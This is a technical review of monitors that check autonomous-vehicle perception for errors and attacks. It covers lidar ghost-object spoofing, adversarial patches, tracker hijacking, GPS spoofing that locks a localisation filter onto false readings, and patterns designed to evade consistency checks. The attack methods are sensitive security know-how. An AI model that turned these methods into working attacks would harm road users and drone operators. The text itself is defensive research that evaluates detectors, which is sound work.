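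The network turns each track into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, it receives a track with four time steps hidden and learns to predict their embeddings, which requires no labeled errors. A standard outlier detector then compares each new track's embedding with those of 18,253 training tracks.

Fertig and colleagues copied 3,841 tracks from nuScenes and raised the velocity in each copy by about 5 m/s at a single time step. They ran three outlier detectors on both the embeddings and the original track data.

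| Input to the outlier detector | Best recall at 1% false alarms | Best recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original track data | 15% | 29% |
| Learned embeddings | 27% | 54% |

The embeddings clearly helped, but one of the three outlier detectors caught fewer errors with them than with the original data at a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching 95% of the altered tracks raised the false-alarm rate to at least 53%.

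Half the tracks in this test contained an error. If only one in a thousand did, a monitor with 27% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise mostly false alarms, and about one in 38 would be correct. A manufacturer could still search the alarms for useful cases, but a vehicle could not brake at every alarm.

Fertig and colleagues also did not compare against a limit on acceleration or a Kalman filter, either of which might catch many of these errors. At two frames a second, a velocity jump of 5 m/s implies an acceleration of 10 m/s², about as much as hard braking on a dry road, followed by an equally sharp change back.

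### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic can state rules about sequences precisely, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For a detector, a rule might be that whenever a confident box appears well inside the image, the next frame must contain a box for the same object. PerceMon, an earlier tool cited in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), uses rules of this kind to monitor perception systems online. A related language, spatio-temporal perception logic, can also express the relative positions of objects.

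Such rules depend on a detector that supplies boxes and classes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* proposes Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which compares image embeddings instead. The engineer supplies reference pictures of a situation, and a pretrained network converts them and the current camera image into embeddings. ETL treats the situation as present when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

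Suppose a robot arm's gripper must not hold an object, and the reference pictures show an empty gripper. In a worked example, the threshold is 0.409 and four successive images have distances from the reference pictures of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The margin shrinks with each image, and the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth, when the gripper closes on the object.

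Experiments in several settings compared ETL's verdicts with the true state using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For a simulated car driving to target areas, ETL's F1 score was between 0.80 and 0.85. A more cautious threshold raised recall for reaching a target from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other monitors that use embeddings. ETL's scores varied widely between tasks, from 0.593 on one that involved sorting coloured blocks to 0.961 on another.

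On five recordings of real robots, ETL scored 0.813 and Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.390. Current models are much stronger, so this result is weak evidence of how ETL would compare with them.

These scores measure how well ETL recognises the stages of a task, not how well it finds a detector's mistakes. ETL also relies on its own perception, and in one of the five recordings it got the order of the stages wrong because different stages had similar embeddings.

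### Which module is wrong

When two outputs conflict, a monitor must still identify which is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a method for locating faulty processors in a computer. Its graph has a node for each module's output and an edge for each consistency test between two outputs. In a temporal diagnostic graph, a module has a separate node for each time step, so a test can also compare its current output with its previous one.

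A graph is $\kappa$-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty node, provided that there are no more than $\kappa$ of them. The definition assumes that a healthy node's tests are always correct, while a faulty node's tests may give any result. For a graph with $n$ nodes, three conditions must hold:

- $\kappa \le (n-1)/2$, so the faulty nodes are always a minority.
- At least $\kappa$ other nodes test each node.
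- For every whole number $p$ from 0 to $\kappa-1$, any group of $n-2\kappa+p$ nodes tests more than $p$ nodes outside the group.

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar should all detect a truck ahead, and each sensor tests the other two. This graph has three nodes, so $\kappa$ is at most 1. Adding a second frame gives six nodes. If each sensor's outputs from the two frames also test each other, the graph is 2-diagnosable.

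The table shows the smallest set of faults that would explain the test results. A test fails when one output contains the truck and the other does not.

| What happens | Diagnosis from the second frame alone | Diagnosis from both frames |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the truck in the second frame | Camera (correct) | Camera (correct) |
| The camera and lidar miss it in the second frame | Radar (wrong) | Camera and lidar (correct) |
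| The camera and lidar miss it in both frames | Radar (wrong) | Radar (wrong) |
| All three sensors miss it in both frames | No fault (wrong) | No fault (wrong) |

If the camera and lidar miss the truck only in the second frame, each sensor's second output contradicts its first, and the longer graph identifies both sensors as faulty. If they miss it in both frames, each sensor's outputs are consistent across frames. A radar fault would then explain the disagreement between sensors with two faulty nodes, while the correct explanation requires four.

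Adding more frames does not solve this problem. With $m$ sensors and $T$ frames, the graph has $mT$ nodes. If $j$ sensors are wrong throughout, there are $jT$ faulty nodes. The minority condition then requires

$$jT \le \frac{mT-1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad j \le \frac{m}{2}-\frac{1}{2T}.$$

More than half the sensors must be correct, however large $T$ is. Longer graphs can therefore identify more faults that come and go, but not more faults that persist.

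Antonante and colleagues first checked the limit on random graphs with 15 nodes and $\kappa = 5$. Their program identified all faulty nodes when there were five or fewer. With more than five, it still detected a fault but became steadily worse at identifying the faulty nodes.

They then tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator. False GPS readings lasting 0.1 to 0.4 seconds also corrupted the vehicle's estimate of its own position. This produced two faults, but identification was guaranteed for only one fault in the graph they used. The monitor detected the problem in every test. It never identified both faulty modules with a single time step, but did so 46% of the time with two.

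### An overturned truck in simulation

In the main experiment, Antonante and colleagues placed an overturned truck in the car's lane in 20 of 40 simulated runs. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of those runs, all of which ended in a collision. The monitor compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and sensor-fusion module with one another and with their outputs from the previous time step. It rated conflicts about objects in the car's own lane as critical.

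| Scenario | Critical alarms followed by a collision | Critical alarms without one | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |
| Night | 99.4% | 0.6% | 3.7 seconds |
| Rain | 91.5% | 8.5% | 4.0 seconds |
| Traffic | 95.0% | 5.0% | 4.1 seconds |

Antonante and colleagues describe the two sets of percentages as shares of cases or tests. But they add up to 100% in every scenario, so they appear to be shares of the critical alarms. If so, they measure precision, not recall. The paper also states that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the accidents, but it bases this claim on only 14 collisions with the same kind of obstacle.

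At 40 km/h, a four-second warning leaves about 44 metres, enough to stop. The false critical alarms in rain happened because Apollo mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. Less serious false alarms were much more common, with reported rates of 4% at night and 68% in traffic. Most came from camera errors involving objects on the pavement or in other lanes.

The critical alarms arose because the camera missed the truck and its output conflicted with that of other modules. Antonante and colleagues did not repeat the truck runs without the temporal checks, so it is unclear how much those checks contributed. Checks that compare the camera's output only with its own earlier output cannot detect a truck that the camera misses in every frame.

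### Objects missed in every frame

If the detector never finds an object, the flicker assertion does not fire and the learned model of normal tracks has no track to check. The temporal-logic rule about confident boxes is not violated either, because it applies only after such a box has appeared.

A false object can persist in the same way. In a test described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a Volkswagen ID.3 drove towards a poster that its camera model classified as a truck. A stationary poster grows smoothly in the image as the car approaches, so a temporal consistency check would probably accept the classification. The lidar model did not classify the poster as a vehicle, and the monitor raised a flag when the poster entered the car's safety zone.

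A car with only one sensor cannot make this comparison. But an object that the network misses still appears in the sensor data, and it may leave traces inside the network even if the network outputs no box for it. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that check a network's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

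An input monitor may reconstruct each image with a second network trained on normal images. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unusual. An activation monitor may record the range of values that each neuron takes during training and raise an alarm when a later value falls outside that range. Output monitors check for low confidence, or for outputs that change when the image is slightly altered.

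In their survey, Schotschneider and colleagues report that input monitors detect obvious anomalies but are less effective on subtler problems such as rare environmental conditions. Activation monitors give more insight into what causes an error but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple, but networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs. They conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks.

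Of the 16 monitors in the survey's overview, only one was built to find missed objects, an earlier one by *TRIM*'s developers. Nine were tested at least partly on image classification, in which the network only has to name what a picture shows. Many of the 16 are designed to flag inputs unlike the training data, but a detector can also miss a parked car on an ordinary street.

*TRIM* computes five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, from the activations of each channel in a lidar detector's early and middle layers. A small network uses these statistics over four frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one in 15% of the test frames.

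The table compares monitors by the probability that each scores a random frame with a miss higher than a random frame without one. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 0.436 |
| Distance to the most similar normal frames | 0.617 |
| Activation statistics, one frame | 0.686 |
| Activation statistics, four frames | 0.704 |

Confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and at least one usually has a high score. Most of the improvement over guessing came from using the activations, and adding earlier frames helped little.

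Even the best version would be hard to use as an alarm. When it caught half the frames with a miss, it also flagged 24% of the frames without one. At two frames a second, that is a false alarm about every 2.5 seconds. Only about 27% of all alarms would be correct. Catching 80% of the misses raised the false-alarm rate to 50%.

The test also does not separate brief gaps from persistent misses. A three-layer version of the monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, with scores of 0.687 and 0.692. The activations may give early warning of misses, but *TRIM* notes that persistent errors may also contribute to this result, since an object that the detector misses now may still be missed 1.5 seconds later.

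## Experiments with sudden attacks

A temporal consistency check should work best against objects that appear suddenly, which a lidar attack can produce. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker at the roadside can make it record points where there is no surface by sending it extra pulses at the right moments. If the points form a suitable shape, the detector draws a box around a ghost object. A ghost a few metres ahead can make the vehicle brake hard.

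### Prediction, alignment and a vote

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a three-step check called 3D-TC2.

1. A neural network called MotionNet receives the previous 20 scans, about one second of driving, and predicts the present scene as a map seen from above. It labels each cell of the map as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. Meanwhile, an ordinary detector draws boxes around the objects in the newest scan.
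2. The program flattens each box into a rectangle and lays it over the map.
3. It counts the labels of the cells inside the rectangle. If the most common label differs from the detector's label, it flags the object.

Suppose the detector reports a car eight metres ahead, and the car's rectangle covers 40 cells. If a real car was there a moment ago, MotionNet might label 33 cells as vehicle and 7 as background, so the detection passes the check. If a ghost has just appeared, MotionNet labels most of the cells as background and the program flags the detection.

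The test used ten driving scenes from nuScenes. You et al. inserted one fake car into each of 362 key frames, about eight metres ahead of the vehicle, and left all earlier scans clean. The fake cars fooled the PointPillars detector in 353 frames, and 3D-TC2 flagged 348 of those frames (98.6%). With the SECOND detector, it flagged 98.3%. The reported recall for cars was lower, about 92%, because it also covers genuine cars.

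3D-TC2 had more trouble detecting smaller fake objects. It flagged only 57% of fake pedestrians with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND. For cyclists the rates were 95% and 46%. You et al. attribute the weak results to MotionNet, which classifies about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists correctly. Even the 95% is doubtful, because in unaltered scans MotionNet gave the bicycle label to only about 1% of the cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes. The vote should therefore reject nearly every real cyclist too, which is hard to reconcile with the reported recall of 97% for cyclists.

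The reported speed of 41 scans a second relies on published running times for the neural networks. The calculation adds 19 milliseconds for MotionNet and 5 for the comparison, with PointPillars running in parallel. Using SECOND instead of PointPillars would take 50 milliseconds and reduce the speed to about 18 scans a second, slightly too slow for a lidar that produces 20.

You et al. assumed an attacker who knew both the detector and the check. But they did not design the fake objects to evade the check, and each object lasted for a single scan. They left attacks over several scans to future work.

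### Comparing the points themselves

MotionNet and the detector both learn to recognise object classes from lidar data, so both can perform poorly on the same small objects. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares the raw lidar points instead of using object classes.

ADoPT predicts where the points from earlier scans should be now. It fits a small neural network to each pair of successive scans, without any advance training, by minimising

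$$L = L_{\text{chamfer}} + 2\,L_{\text{coherence}}.$$

The first term adds up the squared distances between each predicted point and its nearest neighbour in the new scan, in both directions. The coherence term penalises points in the same cluster for moving differently. Without it, fake points can pull the predicted positions of real points towards the fake ones.

The program then merges the predictions from ten earlier scans with the new scan and groups neighbouring points into clusters. It discards every cluster that contains a predicted point, because something was already there. Any cluster that remains consists entirely of new points and may be a fake object.

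Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 on the altered frames that You and colleagues had created.

| Check | Clean frames flagged | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

At ten scans a second, 3D-TC2 would raise about two false alarms every second, and ADoPT about one every 2.2 seconds. ADoPT's figures may also be optimistic, because Cho and colleagues chose its clustering thresholds by comparing detection and false-alarm rates, apparently on the same frames as in the table. They used different thresholds for a sparser attack with at most 64 points, although a vehicle's thresholds would have to be set without knowing which attack to expect. With the thresholds for the sparser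 attack, ADoPT detected 85% of fake cars with 9.3% false alarms.

ADoPT is also slow, taking 2.1 seconds to produce a result. A car at 54 kilometres per hour travels about 31 metres in that time, and the ghost in these tests was only eight metres away. A faster setting took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original detection accuracy.

Most of the missed fakes touched a real object, so their cluster contained predicted points. Cho and colleagues consider these misses fairly harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. They may not be harmless if the fake points make a parked car appear to extend into the vehicle's lane. As in the 3D-TC2 tests, the attacker did not try to evade the check.

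### Real objects without a history

When a child steps out from behind a parked van, the earlier scans contain no sign of the child, so MotionNet predicts background and the child's lidar points form a new cluster. Neither check can therefore distinguish the child from a ghost.

A longer history helps only if the child was visible earlier. Cho and colleagues use ten earlier scans partly to distinguish real new objects from fake ones, and they name hidden objects as a cause of false alarms. Neither study reports a separate false-alarm rate for real objects that have just come into view, and the overall rate can be low even if a monitor flags most of these objects. If one clean frame in a hundred contained such an object and ADoPT flagged every one, those false alarms would account for only one percentage point of its 4.5% false-alarm rate.

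Attacks are probably much rarer than children stepping into the road. If one scan in 100,000 contained a ghost, only about one alarm in 4,600 would be correct at ADoPT's rates for cars. A vehicle therefore cannot ignore an object just because the check has flagged it. You and colleagues recommend that the vehicle prioritise avoiding a collision, but if it brakes for every flagged object, the attacker can still cause an emergency stop. You and colleagues also suggest using 3D-TC2 to investigate incidents afterwards, when a false alarm does much less harm. During the drive, a camera could provide independent evidence, because it would show the child but not a ghost made of false lidar returns.

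To deal with longer attacks, Cho and colleagues propose deleting suspicious points immediately, so that they never enter later predictions. If those points belonged to the child, the child would be missing from the history at the next scan, and the program would delete the child's points again. This resembles the lock-out in drone autopilots.

### Matching the class to the motion

An attacker can also leave an object visible but change the label a perception system gives it. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car with a screen on its back. The screen shows a pattern that makes the following car's camera system label the car in front as a person, which could cause hard braking on a highway.

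PercepGuard gives the track's sequence of boxes to a recurrent neural network, which processes them one at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier ones. The network estimates the kind of object from the boxes' positions, heights and widths. Pedestrians, for example, usually have tall, narrow boxes that drift towards the edge of the image as the vehicle approaches, while a car in front tends to stay near the centre. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the estimate differs from the detector's label.

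PercepGuard does not flag an object just for appearing suddenly, so a child stepping out from behind a van would pass the check if the child's bounding boxes moved as a pedestrian's usually do. The drawback is a delay of about five frames. Man and colleagues put this delay at 0.17 seconds for a camera running at 30 frames a second, but their videos had five frames a second, so the network's input covered about a second of motion.

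PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of tracks on BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, and 8% in a simulator. The rate rose to 17% when the researchers trained the network on simulated driving and tested it on real videos. Because of such errors, they recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planner rather than make the planner ignore the object.

Man and colleagues also tested attackers who knew PercepGuard's parameters. These attackers optimised a patch both to change the detector's label from car to person and to make the boxes look like a person's. The table shows how many successful label changes PercepGuard caught on BDD100K, using images of 416 by 416 pixels.

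| Patch size (pixels) | Attacker ignores PercepGuard | Attacker adapts to PercepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% |

Larger patches gave the attacker more control over the shape of the box. When the attacker could alter everything except the sky, as with a very powerful projector, the detection rate fell to 42%.

A version of PercepGuard that also received the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed caught 99.4% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch. Speed data can help because an object that stays just ahead of a fast-moving car is unlikely to be a pedestrian. Man and colleagues compare this result with the 85.7% in the table, but the higher figure comes from a simulator with fewer object classes, so the speed data may not explain the whole improvement. When the attacker also falsified the lidar and speed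 sensor readings, detection fell to 73%.

In road tests in a parking garage and on a campus street, PercepGuard flagged 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred with the vehicles moving at two miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Adaptive attackers did no better on the road, partly because the physical patches made the bounding boxes jump around more than in simulation. PercepGuard has since missed attacks designed to produce smoother motion.

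The boxes come from the detector under attack, so an attacker who controls them can mislead PercepGuard too. *VOGUES* (2024) is meant to avoid this weakness. It reconstructs an object's components in a process that attacks on the detector and tracker should not affect, then checks whether the components behave consistently over time. It detected 96.8% of attacks on average, with 3.3% false alarms. Attackers who adapted to it needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also uses consistency across space and time to detect sensor spoofing.

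### Motion measured by a separate sensor

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies uncrewed attack boats disguised as fishing or pleasure craft. At a port, a shore camera classifies each boat, and radar independently measures its speed and closing rate (how fast it approaches the protected site). The system flags boats that exceed the normal range for their class. For recreational boats, the limits are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate.

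No public recordings of such attacks exist, so Reifschneider simulated them using records of harmless voyages in United States waters. Each test track follows a recorded approach to a certain distance and then switches to a simulated attack. Positions that ships reported by radio stood in for radar data. At least one of the two limits flagged 93 to 94% of attacks by supposed recreational boats that headed straight for the site at 15 or 20 knots from within four nautical miles.

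The system wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless encounters overall, but 12.3% of those with recreational boats. The attack tracks began with recorded approaches, and the closing-rate limit alone flagged 27% of these approaches before the attack began.

An attacker who knows the limits has to change how the boat actually moves. A boat travelling at 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line, closes at about 10 knots. The system flagged 27% of such approaches from within four miles and one in 30 from 12 miles, but the attack from 12 miles took 70 minutes. Staying below the closing-rate limit from six miles out takes at least 31 minutes, which gives guards and patrols more time to notice the boat. If the attacker turned directly towards the site for the last mile, the system flagged 92% of attacks, but typically only half a minute before arrival.

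The camera's label contributed little to these results. When all classes had the same closing-rate limit, detection of direct attacks at 15 and 20 knots fell by only three to five percentage points. The system needs at least two minutes of tracking to assess speed and five to assess closing rate, so a boat from a hidden dock nearby could arrive before the system can classify its behavior.

### A network trained on the attacks

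*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks on end-to-end driving systems, which may not output boxes or tracks that a monitor could check. One part of its neural network compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and another compares images from two successive moments. The network then classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or small pixel changes that create ghost objects.

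Even brief disturbances were dangerous. On one simulated route, blurring about two frames a second reduced a driving system's score from 100 to 36.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no false alarms in the 1,780 normal ones. The true rate could still be about one false alarm in 600 frames, or two a minute at 20 frames a second. The test route differed from the training route, but the three attack types were the same, so the result is little evidence of how AD² would handle a new kind of attack.

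The test also doesn't show how much the comparison over time contributed. AD² also correctly classified all the samples that contained an attack at both moments or only at the earlier one, so it must have recognised what the attacks look like, not just a sudden change between frames. Sahu and colleagues state that their attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but they have not tested this.

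### Ghosts that last

Many trackers would ignore a ghost that lasts for only one scan. Li and Velipasalar (2020) use a similar property of trackers in *Weighted Average Precision*. Their monitor compares the detector's output on each camera image with its output on a simplified copy, and raises an alarm only if the two disagree for longer than the tracker would keep a lost object. They consider the effects of shorter attacks limited. An attacker who wants the vehicle to brake would therefore have to maintain the ghost over several scans. The tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT did not include such sustained attacks.

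Equipment for injecting false lidar points has improved. 3D-TC2's threat model limits the attacker to 200 points, but *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that can inject up to 4,200. It also simulates ghost vehicles of up to 1,000 points that last for 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds. In these simulations, detectors with better scores on standard tests were more likely to accept the ghosts.

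*ATLAS* tests detectors rather than monitors, but its ghosts would last longer than the history kept by the two lidar checks, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, which is about one second. When a ghost first appears, the history doesn't contain it, so either check should usually flag it. After a second, every scan in the history contains the ghost, and the prediction is consistent with it. To keep flagging the ghost, the monitor would have to store its first alarm or keep the suspicious points out of the history. If ADoPT missed the ghost in the first scan, as it did for 2 to 5% of the denser fakes, the ghost's points would enter the prediction and make ADoPT more likely to miss it in later scans.

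## Experiments with attacks designed to look continuous

The ghost objects in the 3D-TC2 and ADoPT tests had no tracking history, which made them easy to flag. An attacker can avoid this by starting from something the system already tracks, such as a parked car or the vehicle's own position, and shifting the system's estimate by amounts the filter accepts. Researchers have tried this on object trackers, the localisation filter of a working driving system, and published consistency checks.

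### Three false frames

Erasing an object's box is a poor way to hide it from a tracker. Trackers commonly keep a track for 60 frames without a detection, so the attacker would have to fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames. Jia and colleagues calculated that this requires a success rate above 98% per frame, far higher than any attack on detectors had achieved.

In tracker hijacking, altered images make the detector drop a car's real box for a few frames and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the tracker's predicted box, so the tracker matches it to the same car. The filter then treats the displacement as movement and changes the car's stored velocity.

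An alpha-beta filter with gains of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$ shows why a few frames are enough. Suppose it tracks a stationary box 50 pixels wide, and each false box lies 10 pixels beyond the current prediction. The next prediction is 9 pixels off after one false frame, 21 after two and 36 after three. The real box then overlaps the predicted one by only 16%, so a tracker that requires 30% does not match them. Without a match, nothing corrects the estimated velocity of 9 pixels per frame, and the track keeps moving at that speed until it expires. In 60 frames it travels 540 pixels.

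A parked car can appear to pull out into the road for two seconds after the attack ends. If the target is the car ahead, the main danger is that the tracker has to start a new track for it. The tracker waits for six detections before relying on a new track, so the car is missing from its output for 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues tried both versions on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones. Hijacking succeeded nearly every time with three falsified frames, while erasing the box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. Hijacking with a single falsified frame succeeded in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. Parked cars were easier targets because they already move backwards relative to the camera, so a false movement towards the road differs more from their real movement.

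These attacks were tested only digitally, by altering recorded video with full access to the detector and tracker. An attack counted as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any existing track. A printed patch would have to remove one box and create another at the same moment. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work questioned whether this is practical.

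The tracker also had no monitor beyond the overlap rule. If the innovation's standard deviation is 5 pixels, each false box in the example has an NIS of 4, which is just above the 5% threshold of 3.841 but far below the threshold of 23 that gives one false alarm an hour. Together, the three boxes add 4.5 to a CUSUM whose limit was about 12. The large innovation comes afterwards, when the real box returns 36 pixels from the prediction and has an NIS of about 52. A monitor that computes innovations before matching would raise an alarm then, but it would flag the correct measurement. The actual attack placed its boxes as far from the prediction as the overlap rule allowed, so a strict innovation test might have caught some of them earlier.

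### How a filter came to reject the correct sensor

A self-driving car's position must be accurate to within centimetres for it to stay in its lane. Baidu's Apollo system combines three sources in a Kalman filter. GPS supplies a position once a second, inertial sensors measure movement 200 times a second, and a lidar locator supplies a position five times a second by matching laser scans to a stored map. A chi-squared test screens out positions that differ too much from the filter's prediction. The developers reported an error of about 5 centimetres on real roads.

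In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) examined how far false GPS signals could push this filter. To find an upper bound, they first searched each ten-second window of a real recording for the false positions that would move the estimate furthest. In 71% of the windows, even these moved it less than 50 centimetres. A car has to be about 90 centimetres off to leave a local road, and 2.4 metres off to enter the opposite lane. In a synthetic recording without sensor noise, the largest deviation was under 8 centimetres, because five lidar positions corrected the estimate before each new GPS reading.

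However, in 14% of the windows from the real recording, the deviation exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. The logs showed that the chi-squared test had started to reject the lidar positions, which were correct.

A simplified one-dimensional filter shows how this can happen. The figures below are illustrative, not Apollo's. GPS noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in both columns, and the test uses the 5% threshold.

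| | Confident filter | Unconfident filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's stated standard deviation | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Lidar's stated standard deviation | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Largest GPS innovation that passes | 22 cm | 62 cm |
| Gain applied to GPS | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shift in the estimate | 4 cm | 56 cm |
| Largest lidar innovation that then passes | 13 cm | 43 cm |

In the confident filter, the lidar is 4 centimetres from the new estimate, so it passes the test and removes most of the error over the next five readings. In the unconfident filter, the gate is wider and the gain is higher, so one false reading moves the estimate by 56 centimetres. The filter also becomes confident again, because the update treats the false reading as valid and reduces the filter's standard deviation from 30 centimetres to about 9. The correct lidar position is now 56 centimetres away and fails the test. From then on,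 only the false GPS updates the estimate. In the recorded windows, it took several readings to reach this point.

Drone autopilots can suffer the same lock-out by accident after a GPS outage. In Apollo, an attacker can cause it, but only at certain times. Shen and colleagues compared the windows with and without exponential growth and found that the filter's uncertainty at the start and the uncertainty reported by the lidar locator mattered most. Both vary with sensor noise and with errors in matching scans to the map.

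An attacker outside the car cannot read these uncertainties. In FusionRipper, an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker follows in another vehicle and keeps the false GPS offset small. This usually has little effect, but when the filter's uncertainty rises, the car starts to drift within its lane, and the attacker responds by increasing the offset. The car moves in the opposite direction to the offset because its controller steers to correct an error that does not exist.

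Shen and colleagues tested FusionRipper on six recordings of real driving, allowing each attack up to two minutes. On each recording, at least 97% of attacks reached the distance needed to leave the road, and at least 91.3% reached the distance needed to enter the opposite lane. They needed about half a minute on average. On Apollo's own recording, attacks that increased the offset immediately instead of waiting first succeeded 10% of the time for leaving the road and 5% for entering the opposite lane, compared with 98% and 97% for the full attack.

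The headline figures are somewhat favourable to the attacker because Shen and colleagues picked the best attack settings for each recording after the fact. When they chose the settings beforehand, using other recordings, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. They had no map for the lidar locator for five of the six recordings, so they gave the filter the true positions instead, which should have made the attack harder.

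In a simulator, with no real car involved, the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. A real attacker would need a GPS transmitter, precise tracking of the victim's position, and trial rides in the same model of car to choose the settings, but no access to the car's software or its other sensors. These requirements are much lower than the continuous control of every camera frame assumed in the theory of stealthy attacks.

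The chi-squared test limited the damage most of the time, so it would have seemed effective to a designer who looked only at average performance. But an attacker can wait for the half-minute when the test works worst. A monitor that recorded the test's rejections would at least have shown a long run of rejected lidar readings. The success rates are based only on the distance reached, so they do not show whether an alarm triggered by those rejections would have come in time.

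### Plausible boxes against published defences

Jia et al. and Shen et al. attacked systems whose checks were built for accuracy. Two later studies attacked PercepGuard, which was built for security and compares an object's label with the way its bounding boxes move.

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed small boards around a parked car. The extra lidar points slightly changed the position, size and heading of the car's bounding box. The prediction network then predicted that the parked car would drive into the victim vehicle's path. In tests on nuScenes, the predicted path crossed the victim's planned path in up to 63% of cases.

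PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. It flagged so few because the detector's label was correct throughout and the boxes still looked like a car's. The attacks falsified position and heading through small changes, which PercepGuard was not designed to check.

Those changes were not smooth in every respect, though. The positions stayed within about a metre of the truth, but the heading sometimes reversed from one frame to the next, which no car can do. Lou and colleagues therefore wrote a check based on how cars steer. A car with speed $v$, wheelbase $L_w$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$ can change its heading in time $\Delta t$ by at most

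$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan(\theta_{\max})}{L_w}.$$

With the study's values of 2.5 metres and 1 radian, a car moving at 1 m/s can turn about 18 degrees in half a second, and a stationary car cannot turn at all. The rule flagged a scene as attacked if at least two frames broke this limit. It flagged 178 of the 400 scenes, while PercepGuard flagged four. All the scenes were attacked, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate, which could be high because a detector's heading for a parked car also varies a little from frame to frame. An attacker who knew the rule could also try to keep the heading steady, but the study did not test this.

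In the physical tests, a car drove past a parked Tesla at 5 or 10 km/h. The boards changed the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 runs, while boards in random places never did. The researchers recorded the sensor data on the road and ran the driving software on it afterwards, so the car did not brake. The attacker needed detailed knowledge of the software, but no live access to the victim's data. When the researchers designed the attack for one prediction network and tried it on another, the forecast still crossed the planned path in up to 31% of cases.

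*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed specifically to pass consistency checks. It targets camera drones that follow a person. These drones keep their distance by keeping the person's bounding box at a constant size, so they fly closer if the box shrinks. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracking network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella.

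In a pinhole camera, an object of size $s$ at distance $d$ appears with size $fs/d$, where $f$ is the focal length. Let $d_0$ be the original distance, $\lambda$ the umbrella's size relative to the person's, and $r$ the size of the false box relative to the umbrella. The drone stops when the false box is as large as the person's box used to be, which happens at

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0.$$

Suppose the person is 1.7 metres tall and the umbrella is one metre across, so that $\lambda$ is about 0.59. A box half the umbrella's size then draws a drone in from 12 metres to about 3.5 metres. Throughout, the tracker's output matches what a person walking away would produce, so the motion does not look suspicious.

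The adapted version of the pattern also keeps the false box upright, like a pedestrian's box. A second defence, VOGUES, checks whether a person's body parts move consistently. Against VOGUES, the pattern imitates the pose the person held before opening the umbrella. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking networks.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
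| Ordinary tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Plain umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the defence | 60.7% | 88.8% |
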